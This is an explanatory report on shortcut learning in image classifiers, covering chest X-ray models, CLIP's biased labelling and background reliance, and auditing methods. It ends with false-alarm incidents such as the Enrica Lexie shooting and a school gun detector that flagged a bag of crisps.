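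Janizek and two colleagues built a network representative of dozens of published ones, then varied it slightly to create hundreds more. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the networks performed worse on new datasets. Testing a model on data from places that supplied none of its training data is called *external validation*.

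Doing well on X-rays from a new hospital doesn't prove that a network relies on signs of the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, warn that a shortcut may work just as well there. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that looks for the tube could score well at every hospital, because doctors everywhere use this treatment, yet miss a patient who doesn't have a tube yet.

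### How an average hides a failure

Even when a shortcut fails at a new hospital, the average score there may not show it. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT report by Jarvis, describes research in which some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 per cent of patients at another. This figure compares models with one another, so it does not mean that a model failed three quarters of the patients.

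Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four pooled collections of chest X-rays to tell images with a medical finding from those without one. They then tested the models on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Models that were more accurate on the first four collections were generally more accurate on the fifth, with a correlation of 0.86. But within a selection of 55,000 of the test images, about 77 per cent, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that were more accurate on the first four collections tended to be less accurate on these images.

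An invented example with two models and 1,000 new patients shows how both can be true.

| | Accuracy at home | First 750 new patients | Other 250 new patients | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 90% | 70% | 95% | 76.25% |
| **Model B** | 80% | 72% | 75% | 72.75% |

Model A is slightly worse for three quarters of the patients and much better for the rest, so it has the higher average. It still diagnoses 70 per cent of the larger group correctly.

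Salaudeen and colleagues found their selection with a program called OODSelect (OOD stands for "out of distribution"), which works as follows:

1. Train many different models on the home data and record each one's accuracy there.
2. Record whether each model is right or wrong on each outside picture.
3. Give every outside picture a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights to minimise corr(home accuracy, accuracy on the selected pictures) + λ·(S − sum of the weights)². The second term keeps the selection close to a chosen size S.
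4. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the selection.

A program that searches for a bad trend will tend to find one, so the controls matter. Random selections of the same size kept the strong positive correlation, and the pictures that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one. In some collections, the program found much smaller selections with a negative trend. In PACS, which tests whether models trained on photographs and paintings can recognise sketches, the largest selection with a clearly negative trend held 6 per cent of the pictures. The fourth step guards against a fluke in the choice of models, but it uses the same pictures, so it can't show that the pattern would recur in new patients.

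A reversed trend could also arise without a shortcut if the collections apply different standards for what counts as a finding. A model that learned its training collection's standard well would then disagree more often with the labels elsewhere. Zech and colleagues noted such a difference in that Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

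The selected pictures do provide clues. In the X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) or a widened central chest. In Beery and colleagues' wildlife photographs, the selection included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, and tended to leave out daylight pictures with a bobcat in the centre. Someone still has to work out what the selected pictures have in common. The method also needs hundreds of models, so it suits a research group studying a benchmark better than a hospital that has bought one product.

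### What attribution maps can and cannot show

Attribution maps offer a more direct clue. Zech and colleagues made such maps for the network that named the hospital. Its last convolutional layer divides the X-ray into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and holds a list of feature values for each cell. The score of one cell for one hospital is

Y = Σₖ Bₖ·Xₖ + B₀

where the Xₖ are the cell's feature values, and the Bₖ and B₀ are the weights and constant that the network uses for that hospital. Comparing a cell's scores for the three hospital systems gives the probability of each hospital according to that cell alone.

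Some of the strongest cells contained a small metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. The tokens' style and position differed between hospitals. Ye and colleagues write that networks that detect pneumonia rely on these tokens, but the maps can't establish that, because they came from a network trained to identify the hospital.

The maps also made the token look more important than it was. The researchers subtracted the cells' average score before drawing the maps, to make the strongest regions stand out. Without this adjustment, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells in an NIH picture were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Covering the token would have left dozens of other clues, probably including the scanner's grain and the hospital's file compression.

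A map also shows where a cue is but not what it is. If a map marks the lungs, the network may be using signs of pneumonia or the texture that a particular scanner gives to lung tissue. Similarly, a map for the invented pirate classifier would mark the boat whether the classifier relied on its size, shape or paint.

### Clusters of maps and groups of errors

Nobody can study a map for each of 100,000 pictures. SpRAy, the clustering tool that Delzer and Bender tested, groups similar maps so that a person only has to look at a few pictures from each cluster. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and the best-known problem found with it was a classifier that recognised many horses by a source tag printed on the photographs. A printed tag is easier for this method to find because it is small and appears in about the same place each time.

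Another approach starts from the model's errors. In a typical version, a program takes the features the network computes for each test picture, groups pictures of the same class that have similar features, and ranks the groups by error rate. Other versions look for combinations of recorded facts, such as age or scanner type, where the model makes many errors.

When a program divides pictures into many clusters, some will have high error rates by chance. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of pictures wrong at random, and the program divides the pictures into 200 clusters of 25. About two of the clusters will contain seven or more errors, a rate of at least 28 per cent. The auditor should check any suspicious cluster on pictures that the program didn't use to find it.

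Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that even a genuine cluster of errors doesn't reveal what caused them. The X-rays might contain one shortcut, several, or too little evidence of the disease.

### Comparing a model with a model of the suspect

Achara and colleagues, at King's College London, start from a suspect such as the patient's sex and ask where in each picture a model's attention matches that suspect. They use three networks of the same design:

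- the audited model, which predicts the disease
- an attribute model, which predicts the suspect attribute
- a reference model, which predicts the disease but has learned from data in which the attribute carries little or no information about it.

For each picture, the program makes an attribution map from each model, divides it into a grid and ranks the cells by how much credit they receive. It then measures how well the rankings of the audited model and the attribute model agree, after removing whatever the reference model's ranking can explain. This is a partial correlation. With r for an ordinary correlation, and A, S and R for the audited, suspect-attribute and reference models, the *shortcut-alignment score* is

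ρ = (r_AS − r_AR·r_SR) / √[(1 − r_AR²)(1 − r_SR²)]

Suppose r_AS is 0.6. If the reference model's ranking correlates at 0.8 with the audited model's and at 0.75 with the attribute model's, the score is zero, because all three models focus on the same regions. If those correlations are 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.54, and the audited model shares something with the attribute model that the disease doesn't explain.

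The program breaks the score down by cell to map where the two models agree. It makes a similar map for the disease by swapping the roles of the attribute and reference models. It then sorts the pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns and calculates an error rate for each.

#### Results on five datasets

The team tested the method on chest X-rays, celebrity faces, Waterbirds, tissue slides and skin photographs, all with a skew they had planted. In the X-ray training set, 90 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men had fluid around the lungs. On a balanced test set, a ResNet-50's accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between the best and worst combinations of sex and diagnosis. The reference model's gap was 12 points.

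On the X-rays, the shortcut maps concentrated on breast shadows or areas below the lungs, while the disease maps marked the lungs. This makes anatomical sense. The patterns also helped locate errors. When the researchers ranked new pictures by the error rates of the patterns each picture matched, the top fifth contained well over a fifth of all the errors.

They then masked an eighth of each X-ray to test whether the marked regions mattered. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the ResNet and for a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and passes information between them.

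| Region masked | ResNet: accuracy | ResNet: gap between groups | Transformer: accuracy | Transformer: gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortcut** | +0.5 | −5.9 | +1.1 | −7.3 |
| **Disease** | −4.0 | +5.4 | −11.3 | +21.4 |
| **Random** | −1.5 | −5.7 | −6.5 | +23.2 |

For the transformer, masking the region marked by the shortcut map narrowed the gap and masking random regions widened it, which supports the map. For the ResNet, masking random regions narrowed the gap almost as much as masking the marked region, so its results don't support the map. On Waterbirds, masking the shortcut region did not narrow the gap for either network.

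The researchers had more success changing the networks' internal features, weakening those in shortcut regions and strengthening those in disease regions. On the X-rays, this narrowed the transformer's gap by 12.8 points, while shuffling the locations made no difference on average. Five rounds of correction narrowed the gap by 20.3 points, from 36.9 to about 17. The reference model's gap was only 10 points, so a hospital with enough balanced data to build such a model might do better to use it instead.

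A region marked on a shortcut map may be one that both the audited model and the attribute model used little, because a cell counts towards the score whether both rank it higher or both rank it lower than the reference model predicts. Achara and colleagues warn against treating the maps as proof of cause. Their method also can't find an unknown shortcut by itself, because someone has to name the attribute and label it. They suggest using a subgroup search to find candidates first.

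### Whether a masked cue is really gone

*Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) reports that image classifiers keep using cues after their removal, which would make masking a suspect region an unreliable test. Its experiments support a narrower claim, because they kept only pictures in which removing the cue from the image lowered the model's score for its original answer. Removing the cue later, inside the network, often failed.

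They ran the same network on a picture with the cue and on a matching picture without it. At one layer at a time, they took the features at the cue's location in the first run and replaced them with those from the second. They then calculated

W = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

If the score is 8 with the cue and 5 without it, and replacing the features at an early layer gives 5.3, then W is 0.9 and the replacement has removed most of the cue's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer gives 7.7, W is 0.1.

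On Waterbirds and a collection of city and country cars, W fell to a low value and stayed there in 86 to 93 per cent of cases. This happened at a median of 57 to 66 per cent of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and design. Information about the cue had usually begun to spread to other locations before then. The preprint's results need replication, and its main tests don't include X-rays.

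If the result holds, an auditor who masks features late in a network could see no change and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the cue. Attribution maps drawn from the last layers, like those of Zech and colleagues, could also highlight a region the information has spread to instead of the one it came from. Masking the image itself avoids both problems because the cue never enters the network.

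Masking part of an image can cause errors regardless of what the mask hides, as in the radar tests, so the King's College team compared their masks with random ones. And if dozens of regions carry the same information, hiding one may not change the prediction. A larger change than random masks produce is therefore good evidence that a region matters, but seeing no change is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

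### Are misleading maps still useful?

DeGrave and colleagues argue that hospitals should require explainable AI before they use a model on patients. Critics answer that the explanations can be wrong. On ships with tinted hulls, attribution maps barely distinguished training methods that part swaps separated clearly. A doctor who sees a map centred on the lungs may trust a model that is relying on texture from the scanner.

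Maps are a reasonable way to find possible shortcuts, which an experiment can then test. If a map wrongly marks the token, replacing the token with another hospital's will leave the diagnosis unchanged, and the auditor will have wasted only an afternoon. But if a map fails to mark a real shortcut, nobody runs the experiment, so maps are a poor reason to approve a model. An auditor also needs methods that don't depend on maps, such as breaking down scores by hospital, training networks to predict a picture's origin, and having people look through the pictures.

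### Searching a vessel classifier

An auditor of the invented pirate classifier could begin by measuring its AUC separately for each camera type. All 1,000 pirate pictures and 60 of the 1,000 benign ones came from patrol cameras, so a rule based only on camera type would have an AUC of 0.97 on the whole collection and 0.5 within the patrol pictures. If the classifier's AUC also falls sharply within the patrol pictures, it is probably using the camera. But with only 60 benign vessels in those pictures, that second AUC would be imprecise.

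Testing on another coast would expose the camera shortcut only if the pictures there were collected differently. Navies send patrol boats to vessels they already suspect, much as doctors insert tubes in patients they have already diagnosed. If patrol cameras also supplied the pirate pictures on the new coast, the shortcut would work there too, and the classifier would pass the test.

The auditor could next train networks to predict the camera, port, season and source of the label from each picture, to find out which of these a classifier could use as a shortcut. This method can only test for details the navy recorded. To find other shortcuts, the auditor would cluster the false alarms from the new coast and look at them.

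Suppose that 40 of 300 false alarms form a cluster in which the horizon is tilted. Cameras on patrol boats tilt as the boats roll, while shore cameras stay level, so the classifier may have learned to associate a tilted horizon with patrol cameras, and hence with piracy. The auditor rotates the 40 pictures until the horizon is level, and 28 of the labels change to "benign". As a control, the auditor rotates the originals by the same angle and back, with the same cropping, and 3 labels change. The difference of 25 is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the tilt. An attribution map might have highlighted the horizon or the boat, but someone who wasn't looking for a tilt wouldn't have inferred one from either.

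The King's College method could then show which pictures the tilt affects most, because the auditor can make a balanced training set by rotating pictures of both classes. It couldn't do the same for the camera itself, because the navy has no shore-camera pictures of pirates to train a reference model on.

If the search finds nothing, the number of vessels examined limits what the auditor can claim. A shortcut that causes a false alarm on 1 per cent of benign vessels, or about 1,000 vessels on the busy coast, has about a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 300. But one example would not form a cluster. The auditor would have to examine several thousand benign vessels to see enough of these errors to notice what they have in common.

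## Models trained on web images and text: does scale remove the shortcut?

The navy could avoid training on its own skewed pictures by using a model someone else trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures. Those pictures don't all come from one camera or one coast. But the model learns from their captions instead of labels, and nobody has checked how those captions describe small boats.

### Classifying a picture with written labels

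CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a widely used model of this kind. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures and the text that came with them (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another, the text encoder, turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Each training step took 32,768 pictures with their captions and adjusted both networks so that each picture's list pointed in a similar direction to its own caption's list and away from the other captions' lists.

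To classify a picture, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a fishing boat." CLIP compares the picture with every sentence and calculates

P(label k) = exp(s · cos(u, v_k)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(u, vⱼ))

where u is the picture's list, v_k is the list for label k, cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists (1 if they point the same way), and s is a scale learned in training, capped at 100. The user needs no labelled pictures. On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, CLIP was right 76.2 per cent of the time. That matched the original ResNet-50, which had trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

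The probabilities add up to 1, so they depend on which labels the user offers. Suppose a picture of a skiff has a cosine of 0.24 with "pirate boat" and 0.22 with "cargo ship", and s is 100. With only those two labels, CLIP gives "pirate boat" 88 per cent. If the user adds "fishing boat", with a cosine of 0.27, "pirate boat" drops to 5 per cent. Neither number is the probability of piracy, because the formula has no term for how common each class is.

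A model trained on web images and text learns what "pirate boat" means from pictures with similar captions. These probably include film galleons, playground ships and news photographs of skiffs off Somalia. A fisherman's skiff could score highly for "pirate boat" because it looks like the ones in the news. Captions written after an attack describe what the crew did, which the photograph may not show.

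### Crime labels for photographs of faces

Radford and colleagues tested how CLIP classifies faces when the available labels include threats. They had it assign one of 21 labels to each of 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by age, gender and race. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender, three were "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person", and four were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". The table shows how often CLIP assigned a crime-related or non-human label.

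| FairFace category | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| **White** | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| **Indian** | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| **Middle Eastern** | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| **Black** | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| **Latino** | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| **Southeast Asian** | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| **East Asian** | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5 per cent of the men and 9.8 per cent of the women. A photograph of a face can't show that someone is a thief, so all of these labels were wrong. White faces received the most crime-related labels and Black faces by far the most non-human ones, so the errors don't follow one simple stereotype.

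The researchers then added the label "child" and reran the test with the same model and photographs. The share of children aged 3 to 9 who received a crime-related or non-human label fell from 35.0 to 4.3 per cent. The share fell from 29.5 to 14.7 per cent among those aged 10 to 19, but only from 16.3 to 15.0 per cent among people in their twenties. Without the "child" label, the labels for men and women probably fitted young children poorly, so another label often scored higher.

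The probability threshold for reporting a label also affects which labels appear. When CLIP labelled photographs of members of the US Congress, the top labels at a threshold of 4 per cent included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5 per cent, "prisoner" and "mobster" began to appear for men, and "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women. A navy looking for something as rare as piracy would be tempted to set a low threshold.

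More training data did not solve this problem in a later test. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compares two CLIP-type models, one trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, and the other on a version with 2 billion. The labels included "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". With the larger collection, the share of Black women's faces labelled "criminal" rose from 21.2 to 41.3 per cent, and the average probability of "criminal" for Black men's faces rose from 0.22 to 0.65. The labels and photographs differed from those of 2021, so only the comparison between these two models is informative. Two models are also too few to establish a general trend.

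### Animals on unusual backgrounds

A background shortcut is easier to measure, because the right answer is known. For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and tested a small CLIP model, trained on LAION-400M, on the photographs. They kept only the animals for which the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between its best and worst backgrounds. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 "easy" and 5,926 "hard" photographs. The small model recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 per cent of those on grass.

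Wang and colleagues then tested other models on the same photographs. The table lists some of them, with network size increasing from ViT-B to ViT-L to ViT-bigG.

| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ViT-B/16** | LAION, 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| **ViT-B/16** | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| **ViT-B/16** | DFN, 2 billion filtered pairs | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
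| **ViT-L/14** | LAION, 400 million pairs | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| **ViT-L/14** | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| **ViT-L/14** | DFN, 2 billion filtered pairs | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
| **ViT-bigG/14** | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| **ViT-B/16** | ImageNet labels, no captions | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Five times as much data of the same kind reduced the drop in accuracy by less than 2 points. Stricter filtering and larger networks both reduced it much more. But larger networks also make fewer mistakes of every kind, which narrows any gap between two accuracies. The ViT-B/16 trained on 2 billion pairs makes 1.7 times as many errors on the hard pictures as on the easy ones, and the much larger ViT-bigG/14 makes 1.9 times as many. By that measure, increasing model size has not weakened the effect. However, Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions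 hold when they account for a model's accuracy on the easy pictures.

Wang and colleagues chose the photographs because a CLIP model failed on them, which puts CLIP models at a disadvantage and makes the ImageNet result less surprising than it looks. They did this deliberately, because earlier tests used pictures chosen to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet models, which made CLIP look unusually robust.

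CounterAnimal shows that accuracy depends on the setting, but it is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the background itself. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) applied a method meant to classify an object separately from its background, but the drops for two of the models, about 10 and 6 points, barely changed. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traces many of the errors to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture, and confusion between similar species. The small model's accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8 per cent against the sky to 41.8 per cent in trees, but the birds' pose also differs, since vultures in the sky are usually flying and those in trees are perched.

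Wang and colleagues tested whether training on captions helps protect a model against shortcuts, since a caption such as "a polar bear on grass" names the animal and the setting separately. They fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each object usually appeared on one colour of background. Even captions that named both the object and the colour made the model no more robust than ordinary class labels did.

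### False sightings in models that answer questions

A navy could also put the threat question to a multimodal language model, which takes a picture and a written question and replies in words. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested how far such models rely on the things that usually accompany an object. Their program works as follows:

1. GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with the object, such as a road with a fire hydrant.
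2. A separate object detector scores every picture for each of these cues.
3. The program selects the 50 or 100 pictures with the highest scores for a cue and the same number with the lowest.
4. The tested model answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the object is present.

The program does this once with pictures that contain the object and once with pictures that don't. The table gives averages for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

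| Model | Object present, with cue: "yes" | Object present, without cue: "yes" | Object absent, with cue: "yes" | Object absent, without cue: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-VL** | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| **Qwen3.5** | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| **Llama-3.2** | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| **LLaVA-v1.6** | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

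These results are for the worst cue the program found for each object, so they don't show how the models perform on a typical picture. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using them to rank the models. All five models are fairly small, so larger ones may do better.

The last two columns matter most for a threat label. Suppose a vessel's small size misled a model about pirates as much as the worst cue misled Qwen3.5 on average. On the invented coast, the model would then falsely flag 6.8 per cent of the 79,984 small benign vessels and 0.3 per cent of the 19,996 large ones, or about 5,500 vessels. Even if it caught all 20 pirates, fewer than one alarm in 250 would be correct.

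The vision encoder is also a source of the problem. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on the output of a vision encoder, with no language model, and accuracy still fell by about 6 points when the cue was missing. But some errors don't depend on the picture. Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2 reported the object about 4 to 7 per cent of the time even when shown a completely black image.

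### Traces of the camera

The navy's strongest shortcut was the patrol camera, which a person might not notice in a single picture. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) showed that the output of widely used encoders contains information about the camera and how software processed the file. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) investigated where this information comes from.

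Their explanation is that people photograph different subjects with different equipment. About 40 million pictures in a version of the 2-billion-picture LAION collection still carry their camera data. The team sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Camera settings therefore help predict the caption, so training rewards an encoder for detecting them.

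To test this, they selected three sets of 6.4 million pictures that differed in how strongly topic and camera data were associated. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), the sets scored 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396; 0.255 is the natural level. They trained CLIP-type models from scratch on each set. They then had each model match a photograph from one kind of camera, such as a smartphone, to a picture of the same subject taken with another kind, and checked whether its success depended on which cameras had taken the wrong candidates. The models trained on the most strongly associated set were consistently the most sensitive to the camera. Those trained on the least associated set tended to be the least sensitive, and were the best at recognising the subjects.

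In a second experiment, the team created the link deliberately by recompressing ImageNet's pictures with 22 different settings and tying each class to one setting with varying strength. As the link grew stronger, the networks became better at detecting the compression and at identifying the make of camera, which the team had not tied to the classes. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary pictures but rose on test pictures with the same link. A test set with the same skew as the training set would therefore have hidden the fault, as in the invented example of the cows and camels.

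For the navy, a general-purpose encoder may therefore make the camera shortcut easier to learn. If the encoder's output distinguishes patrol cameras from shore cameras, a classifier trained on that output only has to use the distinction. Artificial images may also carry such traces. Networks trained entirely on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression, were about as sensitive to such traces as networks trained on real photographs.

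### Does broad data dilute the skew?

Some argue that broad data dilutes the skew of any single collection, because a hospital's metal token or a photographer's signature can't predict much across 400 million pictures. Radford and colleagues found CLIP much more robust than ImageNet models of equal accuracy. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that removing the training pictures most similar to those in the tests lowered CLIP's accuracy only slightly and left most of its advantage, which critics had suspected came from such pictures.

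The other position is that broad data carries the associations of the whole society that produced it, and no other part of the collection cancels them out. Polar bears, for example, appear on snow no matter who takes the photograph. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that CLIP's accuracy on babies' pacifiers fell by 69.1 per cent when there was no baby in the picture. The crime-label results are at least consistent with this view, though they are harder to attribute to particular captions.

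*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on the Waterbirds dataset without training it on the planted skew. CLIP recognised 88.3 per cent of waterbirds on water and 70.1 per cent of those on land, a gap of 18 points. For landbirds the gap was 9 points. A network that Liu and colleagues had trained on the skewed pictures had gaps of 24 and 26 points. CLIP, which had broader training, had smaller gaps, but its worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than that network's 72.6 per cent. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) similarly found that pretraining ImageNet classifiers on a larger collection weakened the shortcuts without removing them.

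Training on many collections can therefore dilute a correlation found in only one of them, but is less likely to remove one that most of them share. We don't know whether web captions associate "small boat" with "pirate", and none of these studies tested a threat label for ships. Diluting such an association would require many captioned pictures of ordinary skiffs, which people may photograph and post less often than yachts or cruise ships.

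Broad data is also harder to audit. The navy could count its 2,000 pictures by class, size and camera in a few days. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) relied on automatic labelling to count the people in that collection, and the program couldn't assign a race or ethnicity to more than half of those it marked. LAION is public, so an auditor could search its captions for "pirate" and look at the boats. OpenAI has not released the training data for the original CLIP, so nobody outside the company can do the same for that model.

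### Corrections without retraining

A user who can't retrain the model can still change the labels and questions they give it. If they have access to the encoder's output, they can also add their own layer on top of it.

#### Neutral labels

The navy could leave out "pirate" and offer labels such as "open motorboat", "fishing boat", "sailing yacht" and "container ship". Adding the label "child" did little for people in their twenties, whom it didn't describe, which suggests that the list should cover every common kind of vessel. If the navy insists on a threat label, it can run the same pictures through several lists to find alarms that depend on the list, such as one that disappears when someone adds "fishing boat".

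Wording can also cause errors. *From What to How* (2025) identifies over 220 failures in CLIP models, caused by words with two meanings, compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the picture, and visual shortcuts. Fuller descriptions helped most with writing in the picture. A yacht with "Pirate" painted on its stern would be a sensible test of that kind of failure.

#### Questions about what is visible

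The navy could ask the model whether a ladder is visible, rather than whether the boat is a pirate's, and decide separately what a ladder implies. A person can check the model's answer against the picture. The navy can also weigh the ladder by its likelihood ratio in local waters, which it can't do if it only asks about piracy.

However, the answers may be unreliable. When Radford and colleagues tested whether CLIP could detect small details in security-camera footage, such as a person standing in a corner, its results were near random. Surroundings also caused the models in *SpurLens* to make errors when answering questions about visible objects. In the invented pictures, boarding gear has a likelihood ratio of 40. If a model detected all real gear but also reported gear on 6.8 per cent of vessels without any, the ratio would drop to 5.7.

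Telling the model to be careful doesn't reliably help. When Hosseini and colleagues instructed three models to focus on key details and avoid misleading background cues, false sightings with the cue present rose in all three, from 12.5 to 24.6 per cent in the worst case. Asking the models to describe the picture first reduced false sightings in all three. But two of them then missed many more real objects when the cue was absent, so part of the improvement came from answering "yes" less often. The navy should therefore test each question on benign small boats with and without ladders before using it.

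#### A small balanced last layer

With access to the encoder, the navy could retrain only the last layer, as DFR does, using 50 pictures from each group in the piracy collection. Little data may be enough, since Radford and colleagues estimated that, on half their test collections, a layer fitted on about five examples per class would be as accurate as CLIP using written labels. On one collection of satellite photographs, a layer fitted on a single example per class was more accurate.

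The pictures used to fit a new layer have to be balanced, because the layer can reintroduce a skew. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that CLIP lost much of its robustness when researchers fitted a last layer to ImageNet. Balance may not be enough. Hosseini and colleagues fitted classifiers on encoder output and still found gaps for nearly every class, whatever mix of training pictures they used. The navy also has no pirate pictures from shore cameras to balance with. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the same situation as a stress test. Each animal appears on only one background in training, and the pairings are reversed in the test, so a model that relies on the background will fail.

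Stojnić and colleagues offer a partial remedy for the camera. They add one linear layer after the frozen encoder and train it against a small classifier, in two alternating steps:

1. The classifier learns to predict each picture's compression setting from the layer's output.
2. The layer changes to make those predictions as uncertain as possible, while staying close to the encoder's original output.

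Nobody had to label the pictures by hand, because the team compressed them themselves. The layer reduced sensitivity to the camera as well as to compression, and recognition of the subjects stayed the same or improved slightly. The navy could train such a layer without any pictures of pirates. But the method targets faint traces in the pixels, so it would probably not remove visible differences such as a tilted horizon or a low viewpoint.

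## False threat alarms: human checks and rules

Every correction described so far leaves some false alarms. On the invented coast, even a model that relied only on boarding gear to identify pirates would flag about 1,000 harmless vessels. What happens to their crews depends on who receives the alarm and what that person must check before acting.

In three real incidents, people acted or nearly acted on a false belief that someone was dangerous. Only one involved an image classifier, and nobody has shown that a shortcut caused any of them.

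### The Enrica Lexie

On 15 February 2012, the fishing boat St. Antony approached the Italian tanker Enrica Lexie about 20 nautical miles off the Indian state of Kerala. The tanker carried marines to protect it from pirates, and two of them shot and killed two fishermen, Valentine Jelastine and Ajeesh Pink. Italy said that the boat had held a collision course despite warnings and that the marines had taken its approach for a pirate attack. India replied that the fishermen were unarmed and had threatened nobody.

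Italy and India argued for years over who could try the marines. In May 2020, in *The "Enrica Lexie" Incident*, an arbitral tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea held by three votes to two that the marines had immunity as state officials, so Indian courts could not try them. It also held that Italy had violated the St. Antony's freedom of navigation and owed compensation for the deaths, the damage to the boat and the harm to its crew. The tribunal left it to Italy to decide whether the marines had committed a crime, and an Italian judge closed the case in 2022.

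No classifier was involved, so no trained model could have learned a shortcut. The marines also had evidence besides the boat's size, since they believed it was approaching the tanker. But the shipping industry's high-risk area for piracy then extended to 78 degrees east and included the fishing grounds off Kerala, where a small boat approaching a tanker is much weaker evidence of piracy than in the empty ocean further west. A guard can't tell from a warning that covers both places how much to discount that evidence near the fishing grounds.

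### The gun detector at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police officers pointed guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating a bag of crisps after football practice. The county's schools use Omnilert's software to search camera images for firearms. The table combines the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) with the company's account in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*.

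| Time | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **Before 7:04 p.m.** | Omnilert's monitoring team | Judged that the image resembled a gun and forwarded it |
| **7:04** | Omnilert's software | Sent the alert to school and police staff |
| **7:05 to 7:06** | Two school safety officials and a police liaison | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| **7:17** | The principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
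| **7:23** | The first police officer | Arrived to look for a suspicious person with a weapon |

The company's reviewers misjudged the image, but the county's reviewers judged it correctly within two minutes. Police came because the principal passed on an alert that was no longer valid.

According to a Baltimore Banner article based on a report by Maryland's inspector general for education, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal reported noticing that message only after the police had cleared the grounds. Under the county's procedure, principals receive these alerts for information only and should take any concern to the central safety office.

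The students' lawsuit alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation, and that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports that the lawsuit was filed in November 2026 and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

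In both accounts, the original alert stayed open after the reviewers rejected it. Fifteen people had received it, ten of them in the police department, and any of them could still forward the picture. The message also became more certain as people relayed it. The software had flagged an object that looked like a firearm, but the officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon.

#### What the detector reacted to

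The company blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand near his hip, with something sticking out slightly beyond the fingers, and not to the bag itself.

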